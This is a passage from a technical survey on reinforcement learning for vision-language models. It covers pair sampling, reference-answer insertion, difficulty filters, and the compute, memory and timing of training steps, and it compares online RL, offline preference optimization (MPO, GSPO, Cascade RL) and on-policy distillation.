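The second technique, advantage-based batch shuffle, rebuilds the training batch from the selected pairs. Each pair's weight is the sum of its two absolute advantages. In the example, a pair with one right and one wrong answer has a weight of 3.02 and a pair of wrong answers has 0.76, so the mixed pair is about four times as likely to be picked in a given draw. The software draws 256 different pairs in each of eight rounds. The new batch is the same size as the old one, 2,048 pairs, but pairs with high weights can appear several times and pairs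 with low weights may be left out.

The table shows accuracy on Geometry3K for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 25.79 |
| GRPO | 42.64 |
| GRPO with pairwise sampling | 46.21 |
| GRPO with batch shuffle on randomly chosen pairs | 46.82 |
| GRPO with both techniques | 47.88 |

The two techniques add 3.57 and 4.18 points to GRPO separately but only 5.24 together, so their gains overlap. DAPO, the GRPO variant used for comparison in MIRL, reached 45.09. On the 7B model, the two techniques raised accuracy from GRPO's 52.60 to 55.89. Zhu and colleagues report that their method matched GRPO's accuracy using about half the steps and 60% as much time. They averaged results over eight test passes, which reduces noise from sampling answers but doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

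The selection has to keep answers from both ends of the advantage ranking. When the team trained only on the answers with the lowest advantages, accuracy fell to 23.36, below the untrained model. Training only on those with the highest advantages gave 41.26, slightly worse than GRPO. Keeping only four of the 16 answers also worked less well than keeping eight or 12.

### When the model never succeeds

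Choosing among answers cannot help if all of them are wrong, so in S-GRPO, Yan and colleagues add a correct one. The policy generates five answers. If none passes the check, the software replaces the one to which the policy assigned the lowest probability with the reference answer, which receives a reward of 1.

The group's mean reward is now 0.2 and its standard deviation 0.4. The reference answer gets an advantage of +2.0, and each of the four wrong answers gets −0.5. The update raises the probability of the reference answer, as supervised fine-tuning would, and lowers the probability of the model's own mistakes. If at least one of the five original answers passes, the software inserts nothing and GRPO proceeds as usual.

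Yan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on photo captions, geometry problems and chest X-ray reports. CIDEr and BLEU-1 measure how closely the model's wording matches reference texts. MME tests general visual ability, and the scores shown here are for the models trained on captions.

| Training | Captions (CIDEr) | Geometry (CIDEr) | X-rays (BLEU-1) | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 0.274 | 0.116 | 2,333 |
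| GRPO | 0.270 | 0.266 | 0.118 | 2,302 |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 1.017 | 2.311 | 0.340 | 735 |
| S-GRPO | 1.011 | 2.301 | 0.338 | 2,301 |

GRPO barely changed the scores on the three tasks. S-GRPO nearly matched full fine-tuning and kept most of the model's general ability. Inserting the reference answer into every group, including those that already had a correct answer, produced a similar caption score but lowered MME to 2,210.

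These metrics favour a method that trains on reference texts, because copying their style raises the score. The geometry result therefore does not show that the model solved more problems. The method also needs reference answers in the form the model should produce. In the sales chart example, inserting only "2019" would teach the model to skip its reasoning. Yan and colleagues tested the method only on tasks with direct answers.

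Another approach is to start with easier questions. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models*, found that training small VLMs became unstable on complex examples. They began with yes-or-no questions, moved to multiple choice and finished with open answers, using 3,000 training samples for each of three visual tasks. Blind guessing on a yes-or-no question gives $p = 0.5$, so eight guesses are all wrong only 0.4% of the time. But this also means that many of the rewards go to guesses, and questions that are easy for the model still provide no training signal when every answer in the group is right.

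### Difficulty changes during training

A filter goes out of date because the questions get easier for the model as it trains. In a pilot run by the GLM-V team, over half the questions had an accuracy above 90% after 200 steps. At 90% accuracy, 43% of groups of eight are wasted, and the share rises with accuracy. *Skywork R1V2* reports that the proportion of answers with a non-zero advantage fell from about 60% at the start of training to under 40% later.

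Updating the filter from past results takes little compute but is unreliable. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selects maths questions using their past results, then checks them against the current model. Most of the selected questions that failed this check were relatively easy, which suggests that the model had improved since those results were recorded. The GLM-V team reassesses the difficulty of questions during training and samples more of those of medium difficulty.

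*SPEED-RL* (2025) first generates a few answers to each question, and generates the rest only if some are right and some are wrong. With four test answers out of a planned 16, a question at $p = 0.9$ would stop early 66% of the time, saving 12 answers each time. But a question at $p = 0.5$, which is ideal for training, would be dropped 13% of the time.

Developers can also reuse questions or answers that have already proved useful. *VL-Rethinker* (2025) stores answers with non-zero advantages and trains on them again. This saves generation time, but the answers come from an older policy. *Prompt replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) stores only the questions, favouring those with a pass rate near 0.5, and has the current policy write new answers. It imposes a waiting period and a limit on reuse to reduce overfitting. In its text-only tests, accuracy rose faster early in training.

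### What the filter leaves out

Difficulty filters concentrate training on questions the model can already answer some of the time. They remove questions it always fails, even those that test the ability the developer most wants to add. *MMVistaReason* drops these questions partly because they are often noisy. A question with a wrong reference answer can score zero out of eight, just like one that is too hard, so someone has to read a sample of the rejected questions to tell the two apart.

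Filters also remove questions that test skills the model has mastered. If the model already reads printed text well, the filter will remove most text-recognition questions. Training on the remaining questions still changes the weights that skill depends on, and the reward no longer penalizes a decline in it. The GLM-V team fixes the proportion of data from each domain, which keeps every domain represented, but filtering can still remove questions on the easiest skills within a domain.

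For VLMs, a pass rate also does not show whether the model used the image. Random guessing on a four-option question gives $p = 0.25$, enough to pass a filter that keeps questions between 0.2 and 0.8. The same question without the options might have a pass rate near zero and be dropped. The filter can therefore favour questions the model can guess over questions that require the image. Measuring the pass rate again without the image would reveal many of these cases, but it would require generating a second set of answers for every question tested.

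## Counting the compute, memory and time of one training step

Once the reward and the questions are ready, the training loop is the largest remaining use of resources, because it repeats the same step hundreds of times. The compute, memory and time each step needs depend on the lengths of the prompts and answers. The answers are usually longer than the prompts in text RL, but the prompts are often longer in video RL, because 16 frames at 720p become roughly 1,536 visual tokens in a Qwen-VL model.

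### The four phases

*Rollplex* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual synchronous step, in which each phase waits for the previous one to finish. In the first phase, rollout, the sampler encodes the video, runs prefill on the prompt and decodes a group of answers with the current weights. The reference model then computes the answer-token probabilities for the KL penalty in a single parallel pass over each prompt and its finished answer.

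In the third phase, the trainer runs the policy forward over the same sequences, computes the GRPO objective, and backpropagates to get a gradient for every weight. The optimiser then updates the weights, and the software passes them to the sampler for the next step.

The first three phases all have to process the video and the question. Recipes without a KL penalty can skip reference scoring.

### How much of a sample is prompt

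Lu and colleagues counted the tokens in four sets of video questions. The median prompt ranged from about 470 to 5,900 tokens across the sets and made up 79–98% of the combined tokens in prompt and answer. In two sets of text mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, the median prompts had 60 and 90 tokens and made up 11–19%.

*PrefixFlow* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar count for more kinds of task. The ranges below span the dataset medians in each row.

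| Task | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video questions | 800–4,900 | 90–140 | 86–98% |
| Chart and diagram questions | 350–640 | about 130 | 76–83% |
| Text mathematics and code | 100–900 | 5,000–12,000 | 2–8% |

The high shares for video and charts depend on short answers as well as long prompts. If a VLM writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning about a 500-token chart prompt, the prompt makes up 9% of the sample. A developer who trains a VLM for long reasoning should therefore expect a step that looks more like text RL than like the video runs in *Rollplex*.

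### Why decode leaves arithmetic idle

To produce one token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory. It uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per answer in the batch, then reads the weights again for the next token. It also reads the KV cache, which holds the key and value vectors that attention needs from every earlier token.

The H800, the NVIDIA GPU in the main *Rollplex* experiments, can do roughly 300 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte. In BF16, a 16-bit number format, each weight takes up two bytes, and each answer uses it in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Decode therefore needs a batch of about 300 answers to keep the arithmetic units busy. Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 32 prompts on 32 GPUs, with four GPUs sharing each copy of the model. An even split gives each copy 32 answers,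 enough to use about a tenth of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. This is consistent with their profile of rollout, in which less than 19% of the GPU's processing units were active.

Prefill reads the same weights but applies each one to every token of the prompt. With a 5,900-token prompt, each weight is read once and used for 5,900 tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed instead of memory bandwidth. The same is true of the vision encoder, which processes many patches at once.

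*TTRSD* (2026), which applies RL to a VLM at test time, reports an extreme case. One training step of InternVL3-2B on an A100 GPU, with a 919-token prompt and a single 111-token answer, took 13.6 seconds. Generation took 13.2 of those seconds, or 119 milliseconds per token. A forward pass over all 1,030 tokens took only 94 milliseconds, less time than generating one token.

Generation took 96.5% of that step even though the prompt held 89% of the tokens, so token counts alone don't predict time well. The 96.5% figure is also a poor guide to large runs. An A100 should read the weights of a 2-billion-parameter model in only a few milliseconds, so most of the 119 milliseconds was probably software overhead, which a larger batch would have spread over many answers.

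### Counting tokens in one step

Suppose a step has 32 prompts and the policy generates eight 500-token answers to each. The 256 answers contain 128,000 tokens. The total number of tokens the language model processes in one pass over the batch also depends on whether it processes each prompt once or repeats it for every answer.

| Method | 90-token prompts | 5,900-token prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
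| Repeat the prompt for each answer | 151,040 | 1,638,400 | 10.8 |
| Process the prompt once per group | 130,880 | 316,800 | 2.4 |

Long prompts require about 11 times as much work as short ones if each prompt is processed separately for each of its eight answers, but only about 2.4 times as much if the answers share one pass over the prompt. Sharing cuts the work by a factor of 5.2 for long prompts but makes little difference for short ones.

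The count leaves out the vision encoder, which in Qwen2.5-VL processes four patches for every visual token it passes on. It also leaves out the extra cost of attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones and so grows with the square of the length. Liu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Grouper*, give formulas for this. For $G$ answers of length $L_r$ to a prompt of length $L_p$, attention costs, up to a constant,

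$$G(L_p+L_r)^2 \quad\text{with repetition, and}\quad L_p^2 + G L_r(2L_p+L_r)\quad\text{with sharing.}$$

In the example, sharing cuts the attention arithmetic for the long prompts by a factor of 3.9, but they still require about 31 times as much as the short ones. Attention is a small part of the total arithmetic in a large model at these lengths, so the overall ratio stays much closer to 2.4 than to 31. This would not hold for videos with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

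### Sharing a prompt during training

Inference engines such as vLLM can reuse a prompt's KV cache across several answers. Reuse is harder in the trainer, which must also compute gradients for the weights that processed the prompt. Each answer attends to the prompt's keys and values, so each answer's loss contributes a different gradient through them.

Liu and colleagues put the prompt and all $G$ answers into one sequence. Their attention routine lets the tokens in each answer attend to the prompt and to earlier tokens in the same answer, but not to the other answers. They prove that this gives the same gradients as standard GRPO. When the prompt is much longer than the answers, the compute falls to almost $1/G$ of the original.

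PrefixFlow reaches the same result in three stages. It runs the prompt forward once, trains on the answers in ordinary small batches while summing their gradients with respect to the prompt's keys and values, and then runs one backward pass through the prompt. One backward pass is enough because backpropagation is linear, so backpropagating the sum gives the same result as backpropagating each gradient separately, apart from rounding.

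On a text task with long retrieved passages, PrefixFlow made the trainer's update 6.1 times as fast and the whole step 1.90 times as fast. These figures imply that the update originally took about 57% of the step's time. Li, He and colleagues did not run the full training loop on video, but the prompt shares in their table suggest that video would benefit too, while mathematics and code would gain little.

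The vision encoder can repeat work in the same way. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling RL to Long Videos*, note that with 8 to 16 rollouts per question, a system without caching would encode the same video dozens of times in one step. Their system splits the frames across GPUs, encodes them once and reuses the resulting vectors. It also splits the long prefill across GPUs. On eight A100s with 512-frame videos, the whole system made 7B models train up to 2.1 times as fast. If the encoder is also being trained, the cached vectors can be reused only within a step, because each update to the encoder's weights makes them outdated.

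### What fills the memory

Lu and colleagues list what each GPU would have to hold during a step with Qwen2.5-VL-32B if nothing were moved out of its memory. Eight GPUs share each copy of the training and reference models, and four share each copy of the model in the sampler.

| Entry | Purpose | GiB per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer: BF16 weights | forward and backward passes | 7.6 |
| Trainer: gradients | one 32-bit number per weight | 15.1 |
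| Trainer: master weights | a precise copy for the optimiser to update | 15.1 |
| Trainer: Adam moments | two running averages per weight | 30.3 |
| Trainer: activations | intermediate results for the backward pass | 28.3 |
| Trainer: preserved prompt KV | lets the trainer resume after the prompt | 16.0 |
| Reference model: BF16 weights | scoring answers for the KL penalty | 7.6 |
| Sampler: BF16 weights | generating answers | 15.1 |
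| Sampler: KV cache | keys and values of answers in progress | 29.0 |
| Sampler: runtime buffers | working space | 2–4 |
| **Total** | | **about 165** |

The entries actually sum to 166–168 GiB. Either way, the total is more than twice the 80 GB available on an H800.

The entries for weights follow from the model's 32.8 billion parameters, which take about 7.6 GiB per GPU when stored at two bytes each and divided among eight GPUs. The sampler uses four GPUs per copy because the GPUs must exchange results for every token they generate, and those exchanges take longer in a larger group. Using eight GPUs per copy would halve the sampler's weight entry but slow rollout by a factor of up to 1.31.

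The master weights use 32 bits because BF16 is too coarse to record small updates. A change of less than about 0.2% of a weight's value disappears when the software rounds to BF16. Adam, the optimiser, also keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square. Altogether, the trainer stores 18 bytes per parameter before it processes any data, or about 68 GiB per GPU here.

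The memory needed for activations, which include every layer's intermediate results, depends on the data. A batch with more images produces more activations in the vision encoder as well as in the language model. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) describes a training system that recomputes some of the encoder's activations during the backward pass and moves others to CPU memory. This saves GPU memory but adds computation and data transfer.

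The sampler keeps its KV cache only while generating answers. The trainer's 16 GiB KV cache holds the result of processing prompts before the answers exist. A system that runs the phases one after another does not need to keep the trainer's cache through rollout.

Much of the 165 GiB therefore doesn't need to be in GPU memory at the same time. *Rollplex* stores the master weights and Adam moments in CPU memory and brings them to the GPU in pieces for the update. It releases the sampler's cache after generation and loads the reference model only when needed. The sampler and trainer also share one physical copy of 92.8% of the parameters.

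Lu and colleagues tested these measures by disabling them one at a time on eight H800s. Training ran out of memory in all four cases, and it failed in the first step when the training state stayed on the GPU.

### Where the time goes

The clearest step times in *Rollplex* are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs. The table gives seconds per step when the phases run one after another. CLEVRER contains short synthetic clips of colliding objects, LLaVA-Video contains longer videos, and the other two datasets test understanding of real-world scenes and actions.

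| Dataset | Whole step | Generation | Everything else | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | 44.5 | 15.0 | 29.5 | 34% |
| LLaVA-Video | 216.1 | 133.7 | 82.4 | 62% |
| PerceptionTest | 163.4 | 79.7 | 83.7 | 49% |
| STAR | 56.2 | 23.9 | 32.3 | 43% |

Generation takes most of the step time on LLaVA-Video but only a third on CLEVRER. Doubling generation speed would shorten the LLaVA-Video step by 31% and the CLEVRER step by 17%. Developers need to time training on their own data before deciding which phase to speed up.

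The share of time spent on generation also depends on the type of GPU. An H20 has roughly one-seventh of an H800's arithmetic capacity but slightly more memory bandwidth. Its lower arithmetic capacity slows prefill and training much more than decode, so the same run on H800s would probably spend a larger share of its time on generation.

### Working on prompts during decode

Decoding leaves arithmetic capacity idle. *Rollplex* uses that capacity for prompt processing, which doesn't depend on the answers. While the sampler decodes answers, the reference model and the trainer encode the video and run prefill on the same GPUs. When the answers are complete, both models continue from their stored prompt results.

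The method changes only the order of the work. Every phase uses the same weights as in a sequential step, so the policy still learns from its own current answers. Asynchronous systems also fill idle time, but by letting the sampler use slightly outdated weights. Lu and colleagues compared rewards during training with and without the overlap and found no growing difference on any of the four datasets.

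The overlap can save only as much time as the shorter of the two jobs takes. Let $T_D$ be the decode time, $T_P$ the time for the prompt work, and $\Delta_D$ the extra decode time when both jobs compete for the GPU. The saving is

$$S = \min(T_P - \Delta_D,\; T_D)$$

Suppose decode takes 60 seconds, the prompt work 25 and the rest of the step 30, for 115 seconds in total. If overlapping the prompt work with decode slows decode by two seconds, the step takes 92 seconds and runs 1.25 times as fast. If decode took only 10 seconds, the overlap could save at most 10 seconds, and the other 15 seconds of prompt work would still run outside decode.

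Backward passes can't move into that period because they depend on the rewards for the finished answers. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so even with the overlap, most of the trainer's work still has to wait for the rewards.

With Qwen2.5-VL-32B on 32 H800s, *Rollplex* ran 1.23 to 1.30 times as fast as a system that ran the phases in turn on the same GPUs, which cuts the time per step by 19–23%. The comparison system already processed each prompt once per group, so the gain comes from overlapping the phases, not from prompt sharing.

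*Rollplex* was also 1.57 to 2.24 times as fast as a system with 16 GPUs for rollout and 16 for training. In a synchronous step, each half of that system sits idle while the other runs. Splitting the GPUs makes more sense when the software can keep both halves busy.

On the eight H20s, the overlap cut the four step times to 39.2, 197.8, 115.5 and 41.1 seconds, in the order of the table. The speedup ranged from 1.09 times on LLaVA-Video to 1.41 times on PerceptionTest. Competition for the GPU lengthened generation by at most 1.7 seconds.

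These results used the GPU driver's default way of sharing capacity between processes, which was within 2.7% of the best setting on every dataset. Fixed limits could make a step much slower. On CLEVRER, a step took 40.0 seconds with limits of 80% for training and 20% for rollout, but 126.6 seconds with limits of 70% and 30%. Generation took almost four times as long, even though rollout had a larger share than in the faster setting. Lu and colleagues suggest that fixed limits fit poorly with work whose demands change over time, but they don't isolate the cause.

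### Loading videos and balancing their lengths

All the timings above assume that the videos reach the GPUs promptly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Large Vision-Language Model RL Training via Efficient Load Balancing* that they often don't in large runs. Typical RL software loads and prepares visual data on one central machine and then distributes it. The same approach works for text prompts, which take a few kilobytes each. But a 512-frame clip at 1280×720 takes about 1.4 GB as raw pixels, so 32 such clips would take 45 GB before any resizing.

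The FlexRL system keeps only descriptions of the data, such as each video's length and resolution, on the central machine. The worker machines decode and prepare the videos while the GPUs do other work.

FlexRL also addresses uneven lengths. Suppose one of eight GPUs receives a 32,000-token video and the other seven each receive a 2,000-token image question. If time is proportional to length, seven GPUs are idle for 94% of the phase. Splitting the 46,000 tokens evenly would give each GPU 5,750 and make the phase 5.6 times as fast. Attention makes the imbalance worse because its compute grows with the square of the length.

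Large differences in sequence length are common. In logs from production training on image tasks, *RL in the Wild* (2025) found sequence lengths of 435 tokens at one step and 31,280 at another. The GLM-V team evens out the load by redistributing whole samples after rollout, when their lengths are known. *GLM-5V-Turbo* balances batches by the number of tokens in the vision encoder as well as by sequence length, since two samples of equal length can contain very different amounts of image data.

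Moving whole samples can't help when one video is longer than a GPU's fair share of the batch. FlexRL splits such a sequence across several GPUs. It leaves short sequences whole, because every split requires the GPUs to exchange data.

Wang and colleagues report up to 8.47 times the throughput of existing RL systems in tests on 128-GPU clusters. Another version of the abstract, titled *Universal and Efficient Loading Balancing for RL Training of Large Multimodal Models*, gives a range of 4.2 to 7.7 times. Both results depend heavily on how badly the comparison system handles the data. A developer whose workers already load their own videos should expect a much smaller speedup.

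According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, which is weaker evidence than the paper itself, the 8.47 figure comes from a video-only run on 64 GPUs of the cluster. The summary also reports that in an image-heavy run on 128 GPUs, distributed loading alone multiplied throughput by 4.68, balancing alone by 1.17, and both together by 7.67. Balancing alone helped little because the GPUs were still waiting for data.

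According to the same summary, loading could take 57.1% of a step in veRL, the open-source system that FlexRL builds on. Removing that loading time entirely would make a step at most 2.3 times as fast. Loading must therefore have taken well over half of the step in the run with the 4.68 gain. Measuring how long the GPUs wait for data is easy and would show whether loading is slowing a run.

The gains from different systems can't simply be multiplied. *Rollplex* started from software that already shared prompts, while FlexRL's largest gains came from removing loading delays. If loading takes most of a step, the 20% or so that *Rollplex* saves on GPU work is only a few percent of the total.

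### What better software cannot remove

Even if engineers fix the slow central loading, uneven loads and repeated prompts, RL takes more computation than supervised fine-tuning on the same questions. The earlier example, with 32 prompts and eight answers each, shows roughly how much more.

If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, rollout and reference scoring take one pass each and the trainer takes three. With 5,900-token prompts and prompt sharing, RL therefore makes five passes over 316,800 tokens, or 1.58 million token-passes. Supervised fine-tuning with one 500-token answer per question makes three passes over 204,800 tokens, or about 614,000 token-passes, so RL takes 2.6 times as much arithmetic per question. With 90-token prompts the ratio rises to 11.6, because the extra answers account for nearly all the work.

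Long visual prompts increase the compute needed for each step, but they also lower the ratio of RL compute to fine-tuning compute. This holds only if the reference model and trainer each process the prompt once for all its answers. If they process it again for every answer, the ratio for long prompts rises from 2.6 to about 11.

Reference scoring is one of the five passes and is optional. Online RL requires rollout, which takes up a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic. Ordinary decoding produces one token at a time, so a 500-token answer at 20 milliseconds per token takes 10 seconds. Adding GPUs allows more answers to be generated at once, and larger batches use each GPU more efficiently, but neither reduces the time needed to generate the longest answer.

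Updating every weight with Adam also requires storing a fixed amount of data per parameter, though it doesn't all have to be on the GPU. At 18 bytes per parameter, training a 4-billion-parameter model takes 72 GB, not counting activations. *RLLaVA* (2025) reports full-parameter RL of models of that size on a single 24 GB GPU. A developer with little hardware can therefore run RL on a small VLM, but moving data on and off the GPU, or recomputing it, makes each step slower.

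## Choosing between online training, offline training and a combination

Online training generates new answers at every step, while offline training skips that work by reusing existing answers. Some developers run one after the other. *InternVL3.5* compares the total GPU-hours these options use on the same 8-billion-parameter model.

### Whole runs side by side

Each run starts from InternVL3.5-8B after supervised fine-tuning. The offline method is mixed preference optimization (MPO). The online method is GSPO, run for one or two episodes (passes through the training questions). Cascade RL runs MPO first and then GSPO. The score is an average over seven benchmarks, most of them visual mathematics.

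| Training | GPU-hours | Average score | Gain over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | not counted | 53.6 | |
| MPO | about 300 | 56.3 | 2.7 |
| GSPO, one episode | about 5,500 | 57.3 | 3.7 |
| GSPO, two episodes | about 11,000 | 58.2 | 4.6 |
| Cascade RL | about 5,800 | 60.3 | 6.7 |

The InternVL3.5 paper reports that Cascade RL gains more than GSPO with half the GPU-hours, which is true when GSPO runs for two episodes. Compared with one episode of GSPO, Cascade RL takes about 300 more GPU-hours and scores 3.0 points higher. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, MPO costs about $600 and one episode of GSPO about $11,000. A second episode of GSPO costs another $11,000 and adds 0.9 points.

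The gains from the two stages hardly overlap. MPO alone adds 2.7 points and one episode of GSPO alone adds 3.7. The combination adds 6.7, slightly more than the 6.4-point sum of the separate gains.

Individual benchmarks are noisier than the average. The MMMU score, for example, fell from 73.8 to 72.0 during the second episode of GSPO. Cascade RL still scored higher than the two-episode run on all seven benchmarks, by margins from 0.3 points on MathVista and LogicVista to 5.2 on MathVision. The MathVision margin accounts for about a third of the difference in the average.

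The team also measured each stage of Cascade RL on eight models, from 1B to 241B parameters. MPO raised the average score by 1.7 to 3.7 points, and the online stage added another 2.9 to 9.6. However, scores on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning, fell during the online stage on five of the eight models. The team compared Cascade RL with GSPO alone only on the 8B model, so the claim about saving half the hours is based on one model.

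These runs are large compared with those in the research described so far. The medical GRPO run with GPT-5-mini as judge took 883 GPU-hours, and the 200-step GRPO baseline for Vision-SR1 would take 840 at the reported speed.

Developers of closed models publish much less than developers of open ones. *InternVL3.5* lists GPT-5's benchmark scores in its comparison tables but leaves the model's size blank, and OpenAI has not released the number of GPU-hours it used for RL training either. Figures from open models therefore can't show what share of a frontier model's budget goes to RL.

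### How MPO learns from stored answers

MPO trains on pairs of existing answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = w_p\,\mathcal{L}_p + w_q\,\mathcal{L}_q + w_g\,\mathcal{L}_g$$

The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the DPO loss. It depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities during training, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 25, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred answer.

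The quality loss $\mathcal{L}_q$ judges each answer separately. It comes from binary classifier optimization (BCO), which treats the policy as a classifier of good and bad answers. With $s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ as an answer's score, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-\delta\big) - \log\sigma\big(\delta - s(y_l)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a running average of recent scores. The loss pushes the preferred answer above that average and the rejected one below it.

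The generation loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. In the example above, it rises as the preferred answer becomes less likely, so minimizing it pushes that answer's probability back up.

Offline training doesn't require the model to generate any text. The policy processes both answers in a pair in parallel, and the reference model can compute its probabilities once and store them. With about 200,000 pairs, 300 GPU-hours is 5.4 GPU-seconds per pair. If one episode of GSPO covers all 70,000 online questions, 5,500 GPU-hours is 283 GPU-seconds per question, or 52 times as much.

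The number of passes explains only part of that ratio. For each question, MPO makes three training passes and one reference pass over each of two answers, or eight passes in total. If GSPO samples eight answers per question, it makes one rollout pass and three training passes over each, or 32 in total, which is four times as many. The remaining factor of 13 probably comes from slow token-by-token decoding, longer answers and groups of more than eight answers, but the totals can't be used to separate their effects.

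The 300 hours probably exclude the time spent generating the stored answers, because the team took them from its existing MMPR-v1.2 dataset. A developer without such a dataset would have to generate one, but Cascade RL would still use fewer GPU-hours than two episodes of GSPO unless that took more than 5,200 GPU-hours. The team could also reuse the same answers for all nine models in the family, so even 5,200 hours would come to fewer than 600 per model.

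### How GSPO scores a whole answer

GSPO samples answers and computes their advantages in the same way as GRPO. Instead of using a separate probability ratio for each token, it takes the geometric mean of those ratios over the answer:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid I, q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid I, q)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The objective then clips this single ratio:

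$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat{A}_i,\;\text{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

The root keeps the ratio on a usable scale. If every token in a 500-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes 145 times as likely, but $s_i$ is only 1.01.

Averaging also reduces the effect of a single token. Suppose one token in a correct 500-token answer becomes 1.5 times as likely and the rest stay the same. GRPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ stops the gradient for that token. In GSPO, $s_i$ is 1.0008, so the whole answer continues to contribute to the update. When GSPO does clip, it drops the gradient for the entire answer. It also needs a much narrower clipping range, because at 0.2 the token probabilities would have to change by about 20% on average before any clipping occurred.

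InternVL3.5 found GSPO more effective than other methods for both dense and mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights, so a small update can change which weights process a token and make that token's probability jump. GSPO averages probability changes over the whole answer, which makes such jumps less disruptive.

### Why running MPO first might help

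The team gives three reasons for running MPO before GSPO. The model starts the online stage with better answers, so more rollouts are useful for training. The team also observed that stronger models train more stably online. Finally, the answers are fixed during MPO, so the policy can't generate new ones that exploit a weak checker.

All three explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out a simpler one. Cascade RL training used 200,000 answer pairs that the GSPO-only training did not. If stronger models generated some of the preferred answers, part of the gain could come from copying those answers. To test this, the team could have fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers alone and then run GSPO. If that model also reached about 60 points, the preference training would have contributed little.

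A developer who already has suitable answer pairs has good reason to try MPO first. It takes about 5% as much compute as one episode of GSPO, so a failed attempt wastes little. The case for trying it first is weaker for a developer who has to generate the pairs for a single model.

### Prefixes that the model would not write

Offline training teaches a model to continue text that a different model may have written, but in use the model continues its own text. In the sales chart example, suppose both stored answers correctly read the 2018 bar as 55, and the rejected one makes a mistake only later. If the model misreads that bar as 75 in use, it has to continue from a mistake that neither stored answer contains. An online rollout can include that mistake, and if the model then rereads the chart and corrects itself, the reward reinforces the correction.

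The problem grows with the length of the answer. If each step has a 1% chance of taking the model into a situation that the stored answers don't cover, the chance of this happening within 100 steps is 63%. After that, the model is more likely to make further mistakes because it hasn't been trained on such situations.

In principle, an offline method could correct for the difference by weighting each answer by the current policy's probability of writing it divided by the original model's. This fails for long answers. If the current policy gives each of 500 tokens 90% of its original probability, the weight is about $10^{-23}$, and the answer has almost no effect on training. MPO applies no such weight, so it keeps the answer but doesn't correct for the difference.

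The 8B results suggest that offline training gives up a moderate amount of performance on questions with short final answers. MPO achieved 73% of the gain from one episode of GSPO in about 5% of the hours. However, the two methods also differ in their loss functions and amounts of data. A cleaner test would keep the questions and the MPO loss fixed and change only which model wrote the answers.

A developer can narrow the gap by sampling the pairs from the fine-tuned model that is about to be trained. This takes one round of generation, and the first updates then use answers the model would write. The answers become outdated as training changes the model, so the developer may want to generate a new set partway through.

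### Letting a teacher mark the student's own answers

On-policy distillation combines features of both approaches. The student model writes an answer, as in online RL, but a stronger teacher model supplies the training signal instead of a reward. At each token, the teacher computes what it would have written next after the student's text, and training moves the student towards that distribution. A common form of the loss is

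$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I,q,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid I,q,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Yang and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce the gap between training and inference, because the student learns from prefixes it generated itself. It also gives more detailed feedback than GRPO's single advantage for the whole answer. Suppose that, for the 2018 bar, the student assigns a probability of 0.6 to the wrong value, 75, and 0.4 to the right value, 55. The teacher assigns them 0.05 and 0.95. The loss at that token is 1.14. It would be zero if the two models assigned the same probabilities.

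For VLMs, the teacher doesn't have to be a larger model that sees the same image, and Yang and colleagues list several variants. VOLD uses a text-only teacher to transfer reasoning. In Vision-OPD, the teacher sees a crop of the image, which makes fine details easier to read. VA-OPD and ViCuR concentrate the training signal on words that depend on the image or on visual details the student could recover.

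Counting passes over the answer tokens gives a rough estimate of the compute needed. Suppose an 8.5-billion-parameter student learns from a 38.4-billion-parameter teacher. One teacher pass takes about as much arithmetic as 4.5 student passes. Generation adds one student pass and training adds three, for a total of 8.5 per answer. GRPO with eight answers and no reference model takes 32 student passes per question. With one answer per question, distillation would therefore need about a quarter of GRPO's arithmetic, while with eight it would need about twice as much as GRPO.

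A single answer can be enough because the teacher gives a signal at every token, even if the answer is wrong. But the student still has to decode its answers one token at a time, and the teacher's weights take up GPU memory.

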